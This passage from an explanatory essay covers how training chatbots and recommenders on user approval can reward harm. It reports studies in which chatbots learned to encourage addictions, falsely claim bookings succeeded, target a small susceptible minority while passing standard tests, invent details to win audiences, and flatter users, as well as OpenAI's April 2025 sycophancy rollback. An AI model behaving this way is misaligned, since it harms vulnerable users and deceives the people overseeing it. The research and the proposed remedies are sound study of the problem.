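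Long-term behaviour gives some support to engagement ranking. Several platforms have kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. In a 2020 experiment, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. If engagement ranking only exploited impulses, one might expect more people to give it up.

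However, the standard feeds in these comparisons also used measures of quality, so the results don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking. A feed that raises engagement can also change what its users think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) moved people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed. Engagement rose, and political opinions became more conservative.

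### Who may overrule the user?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. Their calculations depend on this assumption, but the model is not evidence for it. Someone who says in a survey that they want documentaries and then happily watches comedies may be describing the person they would like to be. A company that replaces the comedies with documentaries would overrule a choice that did the viewer no harm. This invites the charge of paternalism, which is strongest when outsiders decide which of a person's wishes count.

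A change of circumstances can also look like weakness of will. In Shirali's example, the same person wants calm music while working and the singer while relaxing. Neither wish is a mistake, but a company that combined data from the two occasions might think the user was inconsistent.

Surveys still give an outsider influence, because someone has to choose the questions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

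Relying on behaviour isn't neutral either. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When the company hid like counts by default, 35 percent left them hidden. Many people's behaviour therefore depended on the company's choice of default, and neither figure alone shows how many people wanted like counts hidden.

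A company can sometimes avoid choosing between what users say they want and what they do by comparing what they do now with what they do later. For one group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality measures from its ranking, including those aimed at clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

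In both tests, outsiders judged some content to be poor, and users' later behaviour supported that judgement. These results are a better answer to the charge of paternalism than a survey would be, although increased use over two years could still reflect habit. They also come from obvious cases such as clickbait, so they may not apply to content whose quality people dispute.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a more direct test, a randomised experiment on the social network Bluesky. Researchers assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and more to posts likely to lead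 to constructive discussion.

The engagement feed raised political content and moral outrage by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent afterwards, compared with the newest-first feed. As in the Twitter audit, this increase doesn't show what people wanted. But after the election, people with the third feed, where the researchers had decided which posts to demote, said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

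This evidence has limits too. Enjoyment was self-reported, Bluesky's users lean left, and none of these feed experiments involved a chatbot. But the engagement feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, so a company that logged only those actions would not have learned which feed its users enjoyed more.

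## What models learn when approval can be won at the user's expense

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users and recorded what it learned to do. Some of these users would approve of bad advice or of a lie they couldn't detect. Unlike in the persuasion experiments described earlier, the researchers didn't tell the chatbot which opinions to promote.

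### Four settings with simulated users

The chatbot was a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. In each round, it held new conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They updated the chatbot to make the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, then began the next round with the new version. They stopped when ratings stopped rising.

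| Setting | Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user describes an urge to gamble, drink or steal | Supporting the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
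| Advice on actions | The user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well, except in some of its advice on what to do and its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised the plan and gave advice on how to avoid being noticed.

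In Kongsilp's customer service tests, mistaken thanks from simulated customers distorted the training. Here the chatbot learned to cause such mistakes by falsely telling users their booking had gone through.

### Advice that pays off in the next rating

In the advice setting, the user hasn't made up their mind. One simulated user, stressed at work, asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot's first reply, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation has them do so with that probability. The conversation then continues, and the user rates the chatbot's next reply too. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who go ahead have a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

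Let *r* be the rating of the first reply and *q* the chance that the user goes ahead. Let *G* be the average second rating from users who did, and *B* the average from those who didn't. The average rating for the conversation is then

½[*r* + *qG* + (1 − *q*)*B*].

Suppose users rate the second reply in a conversation 9 (*G*) if they go ahead and 6 (*B*) if they don't. A candid first reply gets a 7, and 20 percent of users go ahead, so the conversation averages 6.8. A first reply that leaves out the risks gets only 6.5, but 70 percent go ahead, so the average rises to 7.3. Training favours the reply that leaves out the risks, although it is worse even by the user's own immediate rating. This happens because the researchers counted every reply in a top-rated conversation as a good example, so the first reply gets credit for the second reply's rating.

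Of the three ways to raise a reward described earlier, only this one works by changing the user. The chatbot left out negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who did the harmful thing they had been considering.

Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, because harmful actions don't reliably lead to good experiences. But a first bet or an impulsive purchase can feel good for a while, and the user may leave a rating before the harm appears.

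Scoring each reply only by its own rating would reverse the result in the example, because the candid reply gets a 7 and the other gets a 6.5. That scoring wouldn't have helped in the therapy-style conversations, which each had only one reply to rate, and where the simulated users liked the encouragement immediately.

### When only 2 percent of users are susceptible

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is implausible for therapy-style talk, because many people would prefer an honest answer about an urge they are trying to resist. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-style experiment with a mix of users. Some were susceptible and approved of encouragement to give in, while the rest approved of sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might hold. The notes described the susceptible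 users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave well with almost everyone else. It treated susceptible users about as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share of the population.

A short calculation shows why the share can matter so little. Let *v* be the share of susceptible users. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by *a* with a susceptible user and lowers it by *c* with anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell them apart, the harmful reply pays only when

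*va* > (1 − *v*)*c*.

When *v* is 2 percent, *a* would have to be more than 49 times *c*. But if the chatbot can tell users apart, it can choose the highest-rated reply for each group separately, and *v* then affects only how many examples the chatbot has to learn from. In a blog post of the same title, the researchers argue that the absolute number of examples matters more than their share. They point out that a language model can discuss Paris even though far less than 5 percent of its training text is about Paris.

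Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way than users are. A user's messages reveal a good deal about the person who will rate the reply, but the chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

Behaviour aimed at a minority of users is also hard to detect. The researchers gave their trained chatbots widely used tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores were often close to those of the original model. The chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original. The test questions don't look like messages from susceptible users, so the chatbot answered them as it would answer other users.

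### Safeguards with mixed results

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. One was adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, which did little even when these examples made up most of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have thought the problem was under control.

The other safeguard was a separate language model that removed harmful conversations before each update. It often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

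The chatbot became harmful in therapy-style talk even though the filter caught most of the harmful conversations there. The blog post suggests that this happened because, among the conversations that passed the filter, slightly more indulgent replies got higher ratings than slightly stricter ones, and the chatbot extrapolated from that pattern to replies far worse than any it had trained on.

The researchers also asked one trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill this user, and the chatbot reasoned that the doctors were wrong. A few passages described exploiting the user, but overall the reasoning looks more like a justification for a learned habit than a plan to earn high ratings. This is weak evidence either way,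 because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### How far to trust the simulation

The researchers simulated these users by instructing a language model to rate replies as a susceptible person might. The experiments therefore show how training on such feedback changes a model, but not how many people give it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough to produce harmful behavior, and that such a minority plausibly exists, because some people like to hear their views confirmed and some rate an answer before its consequences appear. They also argue that an experiment with real people would be costly and ethically doubtful, since it could mean giving harmful advice to someone with an addiction.

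For evidence from real people, the paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on annotators' feedback learned to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. It also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. The chatbot's messages in one of those cases resemble those in the paper's experiments. But these are only a few cases, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable people in the first place.

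Another objection is that an eight-billion-parameter model is small. The researchers found similar behaviour in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards. A larger model might be better at recognising susceptible users, but it might also have stronger safety training, and these experiments can't show which would matter more.

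The notes about each user also made the task easier, because they made it nearly obvious whom to target, so the researchers tried other cues. In one version, the only cue was the user's favourite colour, red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target susceptible users even faster than before. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75 percent of susceptible users and 20 percent of the others.

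These tests answer only part of the objection, because half of their simulated users were susceptible. Suppose 90 percent of susceptible users show a cue, and 10 percent of other users do too. In an evenly split population, a user who shows the cue is 90 percent likely to be susceptible. If only 2 percent of users are susceptible, that likelihood falls to about 16 percent, because the other users far outnumber them. The experiments don't show whether models can learn to target a rare group using weak cues, which is a harder problem.

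### Winning customers, voters and followers

The simulated users in those experiments rated conversations about their own lives. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied messages that compete for an audience. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people with different personalities each chose the message they preferred from each pair. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

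El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters, to imitate the winning messages. The table shows results from a second version of the training, in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement on the original model. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o judged a message deceptive, either because it misrepresented the product or because it contained disinformation.

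| | Win rate against original | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the deceptions were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing said 80 people had died, when the news article had reported at least 78 deaths. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common too.

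El and Zou mostly emphasise relative increases, such as 189 percent more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but the absolute numbers are modest. If each figure comes from about a thousand messages, Qwen's disinformation rose from about 17 messages to 49, which is clearly more than chance. The other increases in the table amount to between 3 and 16 messages each, and any one of them could be luck. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because nine of the ten measures of harmful content rose and only Llama's social media disinformation fell.

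Deception can't explain most of the models' success. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 percentage points more often than an even split, while misleading pitches became only 0.3 points more common. Even if each additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. The models probably won mainly by making their messages more appealing, and they invented some details in doing so. Similarly, when Meta trained chatbots to earn hearts, needless farewells accounted for little of the gain.

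El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants compared pairs of pitches from the trained and original versions of Llama, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent). This is almost the same as the simulated result, which suggests that simulated audiences can predict what appeals to people. The test doesn't show that people reward deception in particular.

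The training data recorded every choice correctly, so noise in the feedback didn't cause the problem here. But the audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them against the product description or the news article. A real customer would eventually find out that the watch case wasn't silicone, but by then the sale would already have counted as a success.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

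Experiments can test whether real people reward chatbots for unhelpful agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how agreeable chatbots already are. When given requests for personal advice, eleven models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

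The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeable version, measured on scales from 1 to 7.

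| | Imagined dispute, first study | Imagined dispute, second study | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who read the agreeable reply were also less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute (50 percent, compared with 75 percent of those who read the critical reply). In the second study, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI rated the source less highly, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

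At least in the imagined disputes, where outsiders agreed that the writer was at fault, participants probably approved more of the answer that was worse for them. Companies can't solve this by tracking return visits instead of ratings, because participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that took their side. They were also about equally likely to describe the agreeable and critical chatbots as fair or objective, so a survey about bias might not have revealed the problem either.

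An important weakness of the comparison is that it doesn't show how people would rate a tactful reply that acknowledged both sides. According to the study's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the results show that people prefer agreement to condemnation. They say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

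In the live chats, nobody established who was right in the original conflict, so some participants may have had good reason to become more confident. Some relationships may also not be worth repairing. The experiments measured intentions after a single conversation, not what people later did.

### Thumbs-ups in real conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has published evidence from ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They had other versions of Claude look for three patterns that could leave people worse able to run their own lives:

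- The chatbot could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending messages that the chatbot has scripted.

Severe cases were rare, and the most common pattern, distorted beliefs, was severe in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. Most distortions of belief came from the chatbot agreeing with users rather than making something up. Users asked it to confirm something they already suspected, it did, and they built on its answer.

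The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of the three patterns had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-ups was again above average. When they had acted on the chatbot's advice or accepted its moral judgement against their own values, the share was well below average. The researchers identified many of those cases by expressions of regret, such as a user writing that a message they had sent "wasn't me". A rating can reflect harm the user has noticed by the time they give it, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy hasn't noticed any and may be grateful.

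This evidence is observational, and the researchers couldn't test how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may rate any answer more generously. The researchers found similar patterns in every subject area, so differences in ratings between subjects such as coding and relationships don't explain the result. The automatic labels are also imprecise. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human rater's label, but the scale had only four levels.

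The results give some idea of how large a susceptible minority might be. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. This share is much smaller than the 2 percent that Williams and colleagues tested, and vulnerable people don't necessarily reward harmful replies. But a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such conversations, and if users rated 1 percent of them, the developer would collect about 3,000 ratings from vulnerable users every day.

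Anthropic doesn't have to train on raw thumbs-ups, so the researchers also tested a reward model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the reward model scored highest. Selecting those answers barely changed the share that were harmful. The reward model therefore lacked the bias found in users' ratings, but it also did little to discourage harmful answers, so it might not offset a second reward that favoured them.

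### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later and published an account of what went wrong.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had a good reason to try this, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

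OpenAI doesn't blame the sycophancy on the ratings alone. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but each may have contributed. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

Changes that each look harmless can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary reward takes 10 points off a flattering answer, and three separate changes each add 4. Flattery still loses 6 points with one change and 2 points with two, but with all three it gains 2 points, so training starts to encourage it. OpenAI hasn't published its actual reward weights or reported retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

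Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, though none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran a small A/B test, in which it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its change in tone. The company weighed their impressions against the positive results and decided to launch.

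The A/B test couldn't reveal the error because it relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. If flattery gets more thumbs-ups, training on thumbs-ups rewards it, and an A/B test that counts thumbs-ups then shows an improvement. Side-by-side preferences and usage measure something slightly different, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest these measures could also favour agreeable answers.

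Meta's A/B test of version 12 of its character model could expose a faulty reward because the test measured usage, while the main reward came from annotators' choices.

At OpenAI, the problem became clear only after the full release. Staff spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI doesn't specify which feedback helped. It may have been written complaints, since users can write that the chatbot has started flattering them, while a rising share of thumbs-ups would hide the problem.

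## Ways to tie the reward more closely to user benefit

Developers can limit the damage from misleading feedback by giving it a low weight or capping win rates, as Meta did, or by counting the code that programmers keep. These methods still rely on much the same signals, so getting closer to user benefit requires information those signals leave out, such as what users say when asked or how the advice turned out.

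### Predicting the survey answers nobody gave

Satisfaction surveys can reveal what viewing records miss, but on the Google recommendation platform described earlier, only about one interaction in several thousand came with a survey answer, too few to use directly as a reward. In 2021 Christakopoulou and colleagues proposed using a model to predict the missing answers. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a 2025 update by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, explains the method and reports a live test.

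One network summarises the user's history, and two smaller networks use that summary. One is the policy, which picks items to recommend. The other predicts the probability that the user would give an item four or five stars out of five. The reward is

engagement × predicted satisfaction,

but it drops to zero if predicted satisfaction is below 0.75.

Suppose someone watches one video for 12 minutes with a predicted satisfaction of 0.5, and another for 6 minutes with 0.9. Without the cut-off, multiplying gives rewards of 6 and 5.4, so the less satisfying video still gets the higher reward. With the cut-off, the rewards are 0 and 5.4. In live tests, both versions reduced unsatisfying engagement, but only the one with the cut-off significantly increased satisfying engagement.

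The main test ran for over a month and compared this reward with one based on engagement alone:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfying engagement, as estimated by a separate model | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement, as estimated by a separate model | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissed recommendations | −3.03% |

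These changes are small, but the researchers altered only one of several components that propose items, and another system chose the final list. The likes, dislikes and dismissals are the most convincing evidence because the satisfaction model was not trained on them.

The satisfaction model has a weakness that Meta found in its own reward models. Information about the user and the context predicted survey answers as well as information about the item did. The model therefore partly learned who tends to be satisfied, which doesn't help it choose between two items for the same person. The cut-off may make this worse. Most interactions with a rarely satisfied user earn zero reward, so the policy learns least from the least satisfied users. The survey answers may also be unrepresentative, because people may respond more often about items they enjoyed.

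Researchers have begun to predict satisfaction with language models in a similar way. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied 36,000 sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Users rated about 5 percent of them. The best prediction model used features such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to the shared project. Its predictions correlated with real ratings at only 0.29, but three large language models that read the full sessions did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23.

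Chen and colleagues used the predictions to compare versions of the agent, not to train it. They estimated the average rating of each version as

average real rating + *λ* × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions),

where *λ* sets how much weight the predictions get. If the model is too generous to every session, the error cancels out inside the brackets. This works only if rated and unrated sessions are alike, and users who left ratings had sent more messages.

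Chen and colleagues report that this method narrowed their margins of error by about 40 percent. That is hard to explain, because a predictor with a correlation of 0.29 should narrow them by only about 4 percent. The model may have fitted the sessions in these experiments much better than it would fit new ones.

Using the same predictions as a reward would be riskier. Pushing code was one of the strongest signs of a satisfied user, so an agent could learn to push code that wasn't ready. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) also only predicts satisfaction. It trains a language model to infer how satisfied people were with AI-written search summaries, and finds that their behaviour adds information beyond the text of the summary. It doesn't use the predictions to train the system that writes the summaries.

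### Working back from one trusted button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used a button that some users press anyway instead of surveys. They studied Twitter notifications, which users could open, reply to, share, ignore or mark "See less often". The researchers could not directly observe whether a user valued a notification, but they assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on one they value. They call such a signal an *anchor*.

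The people who press the button provide a sample of how users behave with notifications they don't value. Comparing that sample with everyone else shows how much each behaviour reveals. In the simplest case, if users value half of all notifications,

P(valued | behaviour) = 1 − ½ × (rate among people who press the button / rate among everyone).

Suppose 1 percent of all users reply to a notification, but only 0.2 percent of those who press the button do. There is then a 90 percent chance that a user who replies valued the notification. If 10 percent of all users click and 7 percent of those who press the button do, the chance that a user who clicks valued it is only 65 percent.

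This formula assumes that clicking and pressing the button are related only through the user's opinion of the notification. That was false on Twitter, where people often looked at a notification before deciding they wanted fewer like it. If 25 percent of those who press the button have clicked, the formula gives a probability of −25 percent. The researchers' simplest model produced negative values for almost every behaviour.

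Their final model allows clicking or opening a notification to affect the chance of pressing the button. It gave sensible probabilities of 65 percent for a click, 77 percent for watching a video, 84 percent for following a link and 93 percent for a reply. The model relies on the assumption that a press of the button is equally strong evidence whether or not the user opened the notification first.

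The anchor provides the kind of outside fact that ImplicitRM lacked, but the method also needs other assumptions. To estimate how people treat notifications they value, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter chose by algorithm with ones it sent at random, and assumed that nobody valued any of the random ones. They call this step a rough heuristic.

The choice of anchor largely determines what counts as value. Favourites would be a poor anchor because people also used them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Even with a good anchor, the high score for replies is questionable, because people sometimes reply because a tweet made them angry. If they don't also press "See less often", the model counts their replies as a sign of value.

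The researchers checked only whether the results looked plausible. They deliberately didn't report engagement, because they wanted to measure something else, and they didn't test whether ranking by the new score made users better off. They suggest comparing the score with survey answers and watching whether more people complain or leave.

### Rating advice once the outcome is known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what a chatbot learns if people rate its advice after finding out how it turned out. In the main experiment, a simulated shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them before buying one or none.

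One version of the chatbot trained on ratings that shoppers gave at this point. The other trained on ratings that shoppers gave after seeing a language model's simulation of the outcome, which showed whether their purchase met the requirement. Each version trained on 10,000 pairwise comparisons of conversations.

The researchers measured benefit separately. A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, and less if a cheaper product would also have met the requirement. With immediate ratings, a seven-billion-parameter model earned almost perfect ratings but an average benefit of −0.71, so at least 71 percent of shoppers must have bought something unsuitable. The model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, the average benefit was 0.18, still far below the maximum of 1.

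A test with 200 real people used another model, with eight billion parameters:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

As the first row shows, an A/B test of immediate ratings wouldn't have caught the problem, because people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought.

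An immediate rating partly reflects what the user expects to happen. A shopper who believes the television has 8K resolution will rate the conversation highly, and the chatbot can create that belief by saying it does. Once the shopper knows the outcome, the rating depends on what the television can actually do, which the chatbot's claims can't change. The simulated outcomes needn't be perfect, as long as they don't depend on those claims. When the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, instead of a model ten times larger, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

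How long to wait depends on how slowly the consequences appear. Suppose each step after the conversation counts *γ* times as much as the one before, and the best and worst possible steps differ by *D*. Liang and colleagues show that ignoring everything after step *N* can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

*γ*<sup>*N*+1</sup>*D* / (1 − *γ*).

If *γ* is 0.9 and *D* is 1, this limit is 9 with no delay, 3.1 after ten steps and 1.1 after twenty.

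Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones, but it is easiest when a specification sheet is enough to determine the outcome. Nobody can reliably simulate how a career change or a difficult conversation with a partner will turn out. To judge advice about these, developers have to wait for real consequences, which leaves them with less data.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested delayed ratings with eight volunteers over two weeks. A browser extension prompted the volunteers to rate chatbot conversations on topics such as shopping, travel and homework. It prompted them to rate a conversation again when a related email, such as a booking confirmation, suggested they might have acted on the advice. The volunteers rated only 71 of the 182 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

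Trust ratings fell in 32 of the 40 cases where they changed. In one case, a participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The overall fall in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), but the researchers tested five measures, so one result of that strength could easily occur by chance.

The study measured opinions and didn't train a model, but it gives some idea of how hard it would be to train on delayed ratings. Even among paid volunteers, about six in ten conversations got no second rating. Delayed ratings also can't be on-policy data for a system that changes quickly. A model on the five-hour cycle that Cursor uses for its coding agent would have been updated eight times before a rating arrived at 44 hours.

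The delay has to come between the answer and the rating. *PRISM-X* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on preferences people had expressed two years earlier. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and people rewarded both traits again. The two-year gap didn't help because people were still judging answers they had only just read. Sharma and colleagues warn that if preference data mainly records momentary satisfaction, standard training on it may not be enough to protect users' control over their own lives.

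Hindsight can also fail when the advice has changed the person giving the rating. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. They show that if only his final opinion counts, converting him is the best policy even over a single step. Unlike the shopper, who eventually discovers what the television can do, Bob may never discover that the theories are false.

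### Penalising changes in the user

Developers can instead try to predict how a system would change its users, and penalise it for those changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a model learns from past logs how people's choices change after they see different recommendations. The developer then uses the model to simulate how a new recommender would affect users before anyone uses it.

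Not every change is bad, so the method needs a standard of comparison. It uses two: the user's preferences at the start, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The second is a stand-in for how people change without a recommender. The reward adds up how well each recommended item suits three versions of the user:

value to the user now + value to the original user + value to the user after random recommendations.

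The design by Everitt and colleagues counts only the original user's predicted clicks. The design discussed here still counts the current user's engagement, but a recommender gains less by creating tastes that the other two versions of the user don't share.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. "Short-sighted" recommenders considered only the next item, while "long-term" ones planned over the whole series.

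| Recommender | User now | Original user | User after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender moved users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. It got the most engagement, but from items that had negative value for the original users. The penalty removed most of this influence and reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The high total in the last row isn't independent evidence of success, because that recommender was trained to maximise it.

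In practice, a company would have to train and test the recommender on a learned model of its users. This worked fairly well in the simulation. A penalised recommender trained only on the learned model scored 15.5 with the true users. But the learned model overestimated the value of the dangerous option. An unpenalised recommender scored 7.2 on the learned model and only 3.4 with the true users. The ranking was still right, so a developer could use the model to tell which recommender was worse, but not how much worse.

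Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real users change in more complicated ways than simulated ones. The method also infers preferences from choices, so it would treat an impulsive click as a real preference. It can also penalise welcome changes, such as someone discovering jazz through a recommendation. For a chatbot, it is hard to say what would replace random recommendations, since random answers wouldn't show how a person would develop without the chatbot.

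Another approach is to penalise bad habits in the responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically read samples from training and write penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A second model applied the penalties to every new response. This kept the habits under control. Without the penalties, they spread to most responses, and even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model didn't score.

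This approach could plausibly have caught the needless farewells at Meta, which anyone reading the transcripts would notice. It is less suited to detecting plausible but false claims or a gradual increase in users' dependence on the chatbot, because a reader may not be able to see either problem in a single response.

### How far ahead the system plans

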